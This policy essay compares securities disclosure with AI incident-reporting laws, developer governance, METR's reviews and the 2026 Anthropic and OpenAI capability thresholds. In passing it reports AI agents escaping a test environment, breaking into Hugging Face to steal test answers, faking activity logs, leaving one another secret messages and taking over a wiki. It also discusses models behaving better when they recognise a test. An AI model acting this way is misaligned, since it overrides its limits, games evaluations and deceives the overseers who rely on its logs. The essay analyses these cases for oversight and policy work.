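For example, a company that discovers a breach on Monday 2 March and decides two days later that it is material must report it by Tuesday 10 March. If the company takes until Monday 6 April to decide, it has until Friday 10 April. The limit is four business days after the decision in both cases, but investors can wait 8 days from the discovery in the first case and 39 in the second.

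The SEC did not start the disclosure deadline at discovery because a company may not know in the first days of a breach what the intruders took, and a hasty announcement could mislead investors. The agency had proposed that companies decide whether a breach was material "as soon as reasonably practicable". According to Gerding (2023), then head of the SEC division that reviews company filings, the agency softened this requirement after comments about timing, accepting that the decision takes "an informed and deliberative process".

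The SEC also gave examples of unreasonable delay. A company may not postpone a board committee's meeting beyond the time the committee normally needs to convene, or rewrite its procedures during an incident to give itself more time.

These limits are fairly weak. JD Supra reports that the SEC refused to create a safe harbour for timing but said that following normal internal practices would be enough to show good faith. A late report is also not fraud by itself, so a company whose normal practices are slow faces little risk from reporting late.

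The rule is stronger on repeated incidents because it counts a series of related intrusions as a single incident. If the same attacker breaks in ten times, the company cannot dismiss each break-in separately as too small to report.

### Reporting deadlines for AI incidents

AI laws appear to avoid the SEC's problem by starting the clock earlier. METR (2026) compared the state laws and the European Code of Practice, and Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) adds details about New York:

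| Law | Clock starts when the developer | Usual deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, Senate Bill 53 | Discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Reasonably believes one has occurred | 72 hours | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Illinois, Senate Bill 315 (from 2027) | Learns of one, or reasonably believes one has occurred | 72 hours | Similar to California's |
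| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Learns that its model was involved in a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The penalties differ far more than the deadlines. For a developer with $40 billion in turnover, the European maximum is $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times California's maximum for one violation. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of California's bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million, and lawmakers narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

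That narrowing mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that agents built on two of its models had escaped a test environment. The agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the test answers. The next month, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services told lawmakers that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report (Mission Local, 2026).

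The legal analysis by Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, helps explain this. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual injury or much greater harm. For the fourth, a model must have:

- used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring
- done so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour
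- shown "materially increased catastrophic risk" by doing it.

The third condition is a materiality judgment, and the developer makes it first. California's clock officially starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, but the developer has discovered one only if it thinks the event meets the definition. So in practice the clock can depend on the developer's decision, just as the SEC's clock depends on the company's.

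Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires facts that a report is supposed to produce. The Hugging Face case supports their objection. After the official spoke, outside investigators reported that OpenAI's agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Those facts are directly relevant to whether the agents deceived their developer, but they do not settle whether catastrophic risk had materially increased.

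A developer can also be slow to notice an incident. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own testing. OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A law that sets a deadline that runs from discovery gives a developer with poor monitoring more time.

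The European Code has a separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches, which developers must report within five days even if no one is hurt. But outsiders may be unable to check whether a developer met a deadline. OpenAI filed a report with the European Commission about a German wiki that its agents had taken over in the spring. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission would not say when it received the report.

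Arnold and Llerena suggest that laws could require a simple notice first and a thorough report later, at least where a fast report would interfere with stopping the incident. They would also base the duty to report on whether an event was unexpected, revealed a dangerous ability or exposed a security failure, rather than on proof of deception.

A legislature could add a deadline, such as 30 days, for the materiality decision itself. The incident would count as reportable unless the developer had shown otherwise by then. Developers would report more harmless events, but a short notice takes little effort.

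### Who decides at an AI developer

AI developers have counterparts to most of the people who check a company's accounts, but the checks are generally weaker:

| In accounting | Closest counterpart in AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | Chief executive and, at Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer | They may also propose changes to the policy they apply |
| Audit committee | Board and, at Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Often hears of a decision after the executives have made it |
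| Auditor | External reviewer | The developer can release a model without the reviewer's approval |
| SEC staff | State agencies and the EU's AI Office | They have much less experience of the subject |
| Shareholders' lawyers | State attorneys general | Only the attorney general can seek penalties under Senate Bill 53 |

At Anthropic, specialists draft the Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They inform the board and the Trust afterwards, unless the company relies heavily on the marginal-risk argument, in which case it needs their approval first. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal advisory group makes recommendations to the company's leaders, whose decisions the board can reverse.

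Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has an unusually wide role, which includes interpreting the policy, approving decisions about models and proposing changes to the policy. Staff who suspect a violation can report it to someone else, and the board receives quarterly updates on such reports. This reporting is a better check on an officer who ignores the policy than on one who interprets it leniently in good faith.

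Anthropic chooses external reviewers under rules that resemble those for auditors. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people involved may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve the choice. But reviewers receive the report up to a week after the board and the Trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. By then the executives have approved the report. An auditor, by contrast, must sign an opinion before a listed company can file its annual accounts.

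Illinois will require annual outside audits of large developers from 2028. The auditor will check whether a developer published and followed its safety framework, but not whether its models are safe. A developer with a lenient threshold could therefore pass the audit by applying that threshold correctly.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for laws requiring "embedded evaluators", outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with some. Such evaluators could see more than reviewers do now, and see it while a decision is still open. But working beside the staff every day may also make it harder for them to stay independent, as it can for auditors who keep one client for many years.

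Attorneys general usually act after something has gone wrong. California's attorney general has opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach, and Alabama's has sent OpenAI a subpoena. Attorneys general can demand internal documents, so a developer has some reason to write its analysis carefully.

### Anthropic's test for redactions

Anthropic's version of the TSC test is whether a report's redactions hide what an outside safety researcher would consider important, and the result depends heavily on who applies it. The wording suggests that a finding by any one of the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust is enough to trigger a review, which makes it harder for a single executive to block one.

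But all four have to imagine what an outsider would think, even though they already know what the redacted passages contain. An executive who finds a conclusion obvious may underestimate how much a reader needs the missing evidence.

The duty also depends on Anthropic concluding that a model has passed the threshold for automated AI research. Outsiders could be most useful in checking that conclusion, but the policy requires a review only after Anthropic has reached it. Anthropic could avoid the duty by interpreting the threshold narrowly, without removing anything from the report.

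Under the TSC test, a missing fact can be material even if no earlier draft contained it. Anthropic's test refers only to redactions, so a developer using it could keep damaging evidence in a separate document and publish a report with nothing redacted.

Anthropic has some protection against this. It must share unredacted reports with at least 200 employees, who can object if they think the public version is inadequate. The Trust can also request an outside review at any time, though it had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to the commentator Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

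Employees have only partial legal protection if they object. California protects those who report a violation of Senate Bill 53 and, in some jobs, those who report a serious danger to the public. A poor redaction under a voluntary policy may be neither. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law does not protect outside evaluators from retaliation. However, Anthropic promises to protect staff who report violations of its policy.

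It would be better for the reviewer to decide whether redactions are important. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) did something like this for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR, but METR does not have to defend a decision to release a model.

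### What METR's reviews found

METR reviewed two of Anthropic's reports on Claude Opus 4.6 in spring 2026. Anthropic's policy did not require these reviews, because the company had not concluded that the model had crossed the research threshold.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined the claim that the model was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against its developer's wishes. METR read the unredacted report and asked more than two dozen questions. It found all five redactions reasonable overall, though it thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. It also checked whether the redactions were material to any of its disagreements, and reported that the redacted information had little influence on its conclusions.

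METR had more trouble with the reasoning. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but had two main objections:

- The model might recognise that a test was artificial and behave better than it otherwise would.
- Anthropic had little evidence of the limits of what the model could do without human help.

Anthropic revised its report in response, and METR removed two significant objections and six minor ones from an updated review. METR also dropped some objections after privately receiving answers that were not in the original report. An outside review can improve a report, but readers of the public version may still not know why the reviewer was satisfied.

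In May, METR published a second review, which assessed Anthropic's case that the model posed very little risk by automating research (*Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic had reported that none of the 16 employees it surveyed believed the model met the threshold. METR found several problems with this evidence.

Five of the 16 had at first answered differently. Three had said the model was likely to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it, and two had said it already could. Anthropic followed up with these five and then counted all of them as negative, though one had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, following up only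 with people who gave worrying answers can bias a survey.

The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as less than a 50% chance. If an employee thought the chance was 40%, their answer would have counted as evidence that the model was below the threshold. In the earlier example of costs and harms, safeguards were worth adding at any chance above 1%, so this kind of survey could not have shown that safeguards were unnecessary. METR recommended adding an answer such as "less than 1%" or letting people write their own percentage.

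METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research while people still chose its direction, so the danger could remain even if full automation was ruled out.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence. It had tested the model itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original report alone. That later evidence was not available when Anthropic released the model, so the company had a weaker case for its decision than METR's agreement suggests.

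This second report summarised evidence that Anthropic had not published, including the survey. Anthropic did not ask METR to judge any redactions, so the company's redaction test did not apply. METR found the miscounted answer by comparing the summary with what Anthropic had told it privately, which a reader of the public version could not have done.

METR's independence was also limited because Anthropic could veto publication of both reviews, though it did not. METR reworded one minor point in the first review to protect confidential information, and it wants future agreements to cover only redactions. In financial auditing, a company can dismiss its auditor, but it cannot publish its accounts with a clean opinion that the auditor refused to give.

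The second review took 52 days, from 6 March, when METR started, to 27 April, when it sent its final versions to Anthropic. A developer that had to wait that long before every release would probably resist outside review. It could reduce the delay by giving reviewers the evidence during testing instead of after the report is finished.

### Changing a threshold

An executive who cannot argue that a model is below the threshold may be able to change the threshold. Developers also have good reasons for changes, because they are still learning which tests work. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, two of which revised its threshold for AI research. Four rules would make it easier to tell an improvement from an escape:

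1. Publish the new wording, and the reason for it, before it takes effect.
2. Judge any model already in testing under the old wording.
3. For the next few models, report the result under both wordings.
4. Get approval from someone whose pay, targets and release dates do not depend on the answer.

Accountants have similar rules for companies that change their accounting methods. An American company may switch voluntarily only to a preferable method, and must explain why it is preferable. It normally recalculates earlier years so that investors can compare results over time. Its auditor must give the SEC a letter agreeing that the new method is preferable. Applying these rules to AI thresholds is an inference. Instead of recalculating earlier years, a developer should show how older models would do under the new wording, but it should not remove their safeguards on that basis alone.

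The second rule resembles the SEC's ban on rewriting procedures during a cyber incident. A company that changes a rule while a case is open usually knows how the case will come out under the new rule.

Existing AI rules cover only part of this. Under Senate Bill 53, a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer first judges whether a change is material, and it could apply a weaker threshold for several weeks before the public learned of it. The European Code requires signatories to record how and why each version changed and to give the AI Office access to an updated framework within five business days of confirming it.

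Anthropic does well on the first rule. It publishes each new version of its policy on or before the date it takes effect, with a list of changes that usually gives reasons. It does less well on the fourth rule, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The board is separate from the team that tests the models but is also responsible for the company's commercial success. The policy does not include the second or third rule.

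Anthropic's change to its security standard in May 2025, eight days before it first applied the standard, shows a drawback these rules would have. The company said it was mainly concerned about large numbers of people getting access to an unprotected model, which was more likely to happen if someone found a way around the filters than if someone stole the model. It added that few employees would be able to steal the model, so protecting against them would not reduce the risk much.

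That may be right. But under the second rule, Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard for Claude Opus 4 or delay the release, even if that standard required more protection than was worthwhile. The third rule would have been much less burdensome, because Anthropic would have had to state whether it met the old standard, and readers could have weighed its explanation against any shortfall.

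Delaying a change can also be dangerous when the old wording is too lenient. Suppose a developer discovers that its test misses an important step in making a weapon. Judging the current model by the old test would mean releasing it without safeguards that the developer now knows it needs. Developers should therefore delay only changes that loosen the threshold and apply stricter ones at once.

Developers and outsiders may disagree about whether a change loosens a threshold. One test is to apply the old and new wordings to recent models. If the old wording covered three of the last six models and the new wording covers the same three plus one more, the change is stricter on that evidence. If the new wording covers four models but no longer covers one of the original three, the developer should treat the change as looser, even though it covers more models in total.

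Some thresholds will still be too flawed to keep even for one more model, for example because every harmless model crosses them. The developer could then ask an outside reviewer to approve an immediate change, and keep the existing safeguards in place until the reviewer decides. The review would take longer than a decision by the chief executive, but the developer could request it as soon as it noticed the flaw, without waiting for a model to cross the threshold.

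## Two thresholds reached in 2026: faster AI research and cyberattack ability

In September 2026, OpenAI rated a model "Critical" for cyberattack ability, and in November Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Both are among the most serious thresholds in the developers' own safety policies. Anthropic's threshold contains a number and OpenAI's is a description, so the two cases test which kind of threshold is easier to apply.

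### How Anthropic defined faster research

Anthropic worries about automated research because it could make every other danger arrive sooner. If AI models speed up the development of better models, abilities that would have taken years to appear could take months, leaving less time to prepare for them.

The company first added a threshold for AI research in October 2024. In March 2025 it split this into two levels, one for a model that could fully automate entry-level research work and one for a dramatic acceleration in progress. Under the current policy, Anthropic considers the threshold met in either of two situations. In the first, its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which has several conditions:

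- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the baseline rate. The new rate must be double both the rate it would expect and the fastest it has seen over at least three model generations, in each case without significant AI contributions to research.
- Automation of research or engineering could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity.
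- If the trend continued, it would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

In the policy's example, doubling the rate turns 9-fold yearly growth in effective compute into 81-fold growth. More generally, if abilities normally multiply by G in a year, then at r times the normal rate they multiply by:

G^r

Doubling the rate of progress takes much more than doubling what researchers get done. In the example, the 9-fold growth comes from 3-fold more compute and 3-fold more efficient training methods. If compute still grows 3-fold, methods must improve 27-fold to reach 81-fold overall (9 × 9), which is three years of normal improvement (3 × 3 × 3) in one year.

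Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much researchers' effective output would have to rise for better methods to be found two to three times faster, the speed-up she considers necessary. Finding better methods requires both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments get no extra compute, output has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. The required increase today might be nearer ten times, because researchers use up the easy ideas faster.

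These assumptions are rough, but they show why a developer can't judge whether it has reached this threshold by asking staff how much more productive they feel. If an employee reports getting twice as much done, the company is probably still well below the threshold.

### The April and July rewrites

Anthropic revised the threshold twice in 2026 after introducing a new version of its policy in February. It described the April changes as mostly clarifications, though some were substantive and meant to make the wording "better reflect our underlying intent".

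In the July revision, which took effect on the 8th, Anthropic decided that AI assistance should not count toward the threshold if it only offsets a slowdown from other causes. Suppose progress would have slowed from 9-fold to 3-fold a year without AI, which is half the normal rate on a logarithmic scale, and AI brings it back to 9-fold. AI has doubled the rate compared with a world without it, but progress is no faster than before. If other factors keep slowing research as much as AI speeds it up, the trend may continue unchanged. The company wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace, but it admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

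The reasoning fits that aim. But the revision also excluded a situation that someone could have argued crossed the threshold, and it took effect a week before 15 July, the date on which Anthropic's next risk report would assess its models. No evidence suggests that Anthropic changed the wording to get a particular result. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought the new definition was harder to follow but acceptable. More generally, he expects developers to change a threshold when a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and he wants a much higher bar for changing rules in response to a pending event.

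### From August to November

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that it had not met the threshold. AI was making its research significantly faster, but its leading indicators, which change before the scores of finished models do, suggested an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2" (quoted in Zinner).

The report also covered Model 2, an unreleased system somewhat more capable than any model Anthropic had released. Anthropic was "less confident" in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

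In the private version of the report, Anthropic was more hesitant about the acceleration. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company's central estimate was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR read the private version and calculated that Anthropic's figures for one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. In it, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic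 leaned towards thinking the models had not.

"Less than a factor of 2" is accurate for 1.97, just as a company that rounds 22.5 cents up to 23 has reported its earnings accurately. But a reader could equally take the phrase to mean 1.3. The public wording also hid Anthropic's uncertainty, and that omission probably matters more than the lack of an exact figure. A safety researcher deciding whether to trust the conclusion would want to know that Anthropic thought the opposite was plausible.

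By then Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which meant filing a prospectus describing its business and risks with the SEC. Its account of the threshold changed over 15 days:

- **26 October.** The first filing warned that Anthropic might not identify a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred".
- **2 November.** An amendment added that this had already happened in the past. It also disclosed that internal estimates and expectations for future models indicated that the company "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress, as quoted by Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.
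- **9 November.** In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".
- **10 November.** A second amendment announced that Anthropic had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The company deleted a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

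The statements of 9 and 10 November are compatible, although they look contradictory. The system card was about one model, whereas the prospectus was about the company's rate of progress, and the policy lets Anthropic count progress that it expects. This makes sense because by the time a model's test scores show faster progress, the research behind it is finished, so a company that waited for the scores would always decide late. The Second Circuit similarly found that the Texas mining company's drill hole in Ontario was material long before anyone had proved that there was a mine.

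The drawback is that outsiders can't easily check an expectation. The filing does not specify the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when.

### Why the number could not settle the matter

A doubling sounds precise, but by November there were several estimates of the acceleration, and they measured different things:

| Estimate | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
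| 1.97 | One of Anthropic's leading indicators, for the report covering models up to 15 July | METR's calculation from the private August report |
| About 1.9 (interval of 1.5 to 2.8) | Benchmark scores after October 2025, compared with the earlier trend | METR's own analysis |
| About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) | Progress on well-specified tasks as of October 2026 | The judgment of most of METR's team, using all the evidence |

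METR's 1.9 comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. The estimate also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed. If a model goes from solving 60% of the tasks to solving 80%, its ability may have risen a little or a lot, depending on how much harder the extra tasks were. Other assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

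These ranges are wider than they look, because growth compounds. With the policy's baseline of 9-fold growth a year, a rate 1.97 times normal gives about 76-fold growth in a year, close to the 81-fold the threshold requires. A rate 1.1 times normal gives 11-fold growth, and 2.9 times normal gives 585-fold. The benchmark data are therefore consistent both with almost no acceleration and with far more than the threshold requires.

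The estimate also changed as researchers added models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, traces it from at least 1.5 in a September system card to about 1.7 in a later one. It then reached about 1.9 once METR included models Anthropic had not released, so an estimate based only on public models would have been lower.

The baseline was also debatable. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest extended progress without much help from AI. For example, if scores rose by an average of 10 points a year in the earlier period, by 12 a year in its fastest long stretch, and by 20 a year now, the rate has doubled relative to the average but is only about 1.7 times the fastest stretch. METR noted that relatively slow progress before late 2025 could exaggerate the later increase. Companies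 have defended accounting errors with a similar argument, that the errors looked large only because the profits they were compared with were abnormally low.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It thought factors besides AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff had no consensus, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts METR's figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. That would still be enough under the policy, which requires only that the doubling be plausibly due in substantial part to automation.

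Reasonable people therefore disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the redacted evidence, concluded from METR's published findings that it already had. The researchers who leaned the other way were judging the models of July, three months earlier, so some of the disagreement may only be about dates.

More data might narrow the range, but a developer shouldn't need to know whether the true figure is 1.9 or 2.1. With an estimate this close, the chance of being over the threshold is substantial, far above the 1% at which safeguards were worth adding in the earlier invented example. If Anthropic had set an early trigger at 1.5, much as auditors work to performance materiality, it would have reached that trigger by September at the latest. The company acknowledges in its policy that earlier thresholds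 with less demanding responses may be sensible, but it has not added one for AI research.

### Why the news came in a prospectus

Anthropic announced its determination to investors first. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page two days later.

A prospectus carries legal risks that a voluntary policy does not. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, misstates a material fact or leaves out one needed to make it accurate. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Such an error could be very expensive for Anthropic, whose *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, describes a planned offering of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or about $58 billion to $64 billion in total.

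Misjudging a threshold in a voluntary safety policy carries no comparable liability. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk comes closest, but it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

The difference may have affected the wording. In the first filing, Anthropic warned that it might miss an acceleration, and in the second it admitted that it had missed one. Securities lawyers tend to insist on this kind of change, because a company can mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against Alphabet, Google's parent company, partly on that ground.

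But liability does not explain the whole sequence, because the 26 October filing carried the same legal risk as the 10 November one and contained no determination. Something else must have changed in between, perhaps Anthropic's forecasts or its reading of METR's work, which ended on 29 October. The company also had mixed motives, since a warning in a prospectus protects it from lawsuits, but news that its research is speeding up could attract buyers.

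The most cautious explanation is that securities law gave Anthropic a reason to disclose its conclusion promptly and plainly, whatever led the company to reach it. No source establishes more than that. The two documents also have different readers. An investor wants to know whether the acceleration will affect profits, costs or regulation, and may not need the technical evidence a safety researcher would look for.

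### What crossing the threshold required

Reaching the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to pause. Its policy instead lists what the company plans to do:

- Complete ambitious research projects on security, aimed at protecting its systems from the world's best-resourced attackers.
- Keep central records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and training that departs from the company's published principles.
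- Assess its models' behaviour systematically, including by examining their internal workings.
- Improve its own attempts to break its safeguards until they find more weaknesses than the outside participants in its reward programme do.
- Publish risk reports on all of this, with review by at least one independent expert body.

The industry-wide recommendations go further, though Anthropic does not promise to follow them alone. Under them, a developer should make a strong argument that even state-backed attackers and its own most privileged employees could not use its models to cause a catastrophe.

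In the 10 November filing, the company said it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, was still assessing the data, and would publish further reports. Its next regular risk report is due by mid-February 2027.

The way Anthropic met the threshold also exposed a gap in its policy. The policy requires outside review of a heavily redacted report only if the report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold. In November the company as a whole met the threshold because of models it did not yet have, but its newest released model did not meet it. Read literally, the rule might not apply to a report that covers only current models. The separate plan for outside review in the list above should close most of this gap, and Anthropic may read the rule more broadly.

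Anthropic gave METR far more access than the rule required. From 12 August to 29 October, METR received internal training metrics and benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed staff, though it did not test those models itself. The terms had also improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered another part of the August report, and Anthropic could veto it. For the November work, Anthropic could only redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so.

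*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic used that right to redact most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

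That is a serious argument, because publishing how to speed up research could cause the acceleration that the threshold is meant to warn of. It is a weaker reason for keeping the evidence from everyone, since a regulator bound to confidentiality could examine all of it without passing it to a rival. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should ask to see it. The redacted material included forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence Anthropic's determination rests on. METR listed what it could not discuss and flagged where a redaction affected its conclusions, but it conceded that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

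### OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks

OpenAI's threshold contains no multiple and no baseline year. Under its 2025 framework, a model can reach Critical in cybersecurity in either of two ways:

- With the right tools, it finds previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems, and develops working attacks on them, without human help.
- Given only a general goal, it devises and carries out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

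This threshold doesn't depend on competitors' progress. Words such as "many" and "well-protected" still leave room for judgment, but an outsider can at least imagine a test that would show whether a model had crossed the threshold.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused parts of the development of Astra, its next major model, after internal tests showed significant progress in coding and cybersecurity. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported in its headline that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold, while Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release because it could not rule out critical abilities.

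The distinction affects whether OpenAI followed its framework, which requires a halt once a model reaches Critical. If Astra had already reached that level, pausing only parts of the work seems to fall short of that requirement. If OpenAI could not rule it out, the company acted before it had to, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. OpenAI formally rated the model Critical only in September, which fits the second reading better.

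OpenAI was also rewriting its framework in August, so it was applying a threshold that it was reconsidering. Unlike Anthropic's July revision, OpenAI's rewrite had not taken effect when the company made its rating.

The halt after a Critical rating lasts only until OpenAI itself decides that it has specified adequate safeguards. By December 2026, a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available to the public. How much protection the threshold provided therefore depends on how good those safeguards are, which the rating does not show.

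On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published further evidence for the rating. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) reports that both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The network was well protected and had no planted way in, and both models did original security research to get through. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

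The conditions favoured the models because the institute switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them more access at the start than intended. The first way of reaching Critical requires "many" real critical systems, and the test used one simulated network, so the result provides little evidence about it. The result is more relevant to the second way, because the models planned and completed a whole attack on a well-protected target. The institute concluded that the result supports OpenAI's rating for both models.

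No model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended test network until April. Two models have now beaten its hardest network on every attempt, so the institute can no longer use this test to tell which of them is more dangerous.

### The two cases compared

| | Anthropic and automated research | OpenAI and cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| What the threshold describes | The company's overall rate of progress | What one model can do |
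| Main evidence | Forecasts, training metrics and benchmark trends | Internal tests, later supported by a government test |
| Required response | Security, monitoring and reporting projects | A halt until OpenAI specifies adequate safeguards |
| Outside check | METR examined private data but did not test the unreleased models | The UK institute tested the models on its own network |

Anthropic's number did not make its threshold clearer, because the company had to choose a measure of ability, a baseline period and an explanation for the change, and each choice could determine whether the result was above or below 2. OpenAI's description leaves terms undefined, but a single successful attack on a realistic target is evidence that most people can understand.

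Part of the reason is that a tester can watch a model break into a network but can't watch the rate of progress double. A faster rate appears only in a trend, and the cause of a trend is always open to dispute. Anthropic might improve its definition by adding observable events, such as a model completing a research project that would normally take a team several months. Such events would not measure acceleration directly, but reviewers could agree on whether they had happened.

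Both companies acted before they had proof. Anthropic relied on its expectations, and OpenAI slowed down because of a possibility it could not rule out. The probability-and-magnitude test from *Basic v. Levinson* supports both decisions, since the possible harm is large and evidence that arrives after the harm is of little use. Anthropic's August report is harder to defend under that test, because the company thought it plausible that it had already exceeded the factor of 2 but treated the threshold as unmet for almost three more months.

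GovAI's researchers had worried that a company facing a pause would avoid declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold. OpenAI faced a halt and still made the declaration, two months before Anthropic, whose policy demanded much less. One case can't overturn the general point about incentives, and OpenAI's situation was clearly unusual. In July, its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, which would have made it awkward to argue that its next model posed no unusual danger in cybersecurity. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's models had also hacked real websites, during a test that accidentally gave them internet access. However, that incident was not evidence about the pace of Anthropic's research.

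For its outside check, METR could look at confidential trends and interview the people who understood them, but readers could not follow much of its reasoning. The UK institute owned the network used in its test, so it could describe the test openly, but its report came after OpenAI had made its rating. An evaluator checking a research threshold needs METR's kind of access, because no external test can measure how fast a company is improving. For a cyberattack threshold, the developer could give the model to a body like the institute before deciding on the rating, so that the public could see the result alongside the decision.
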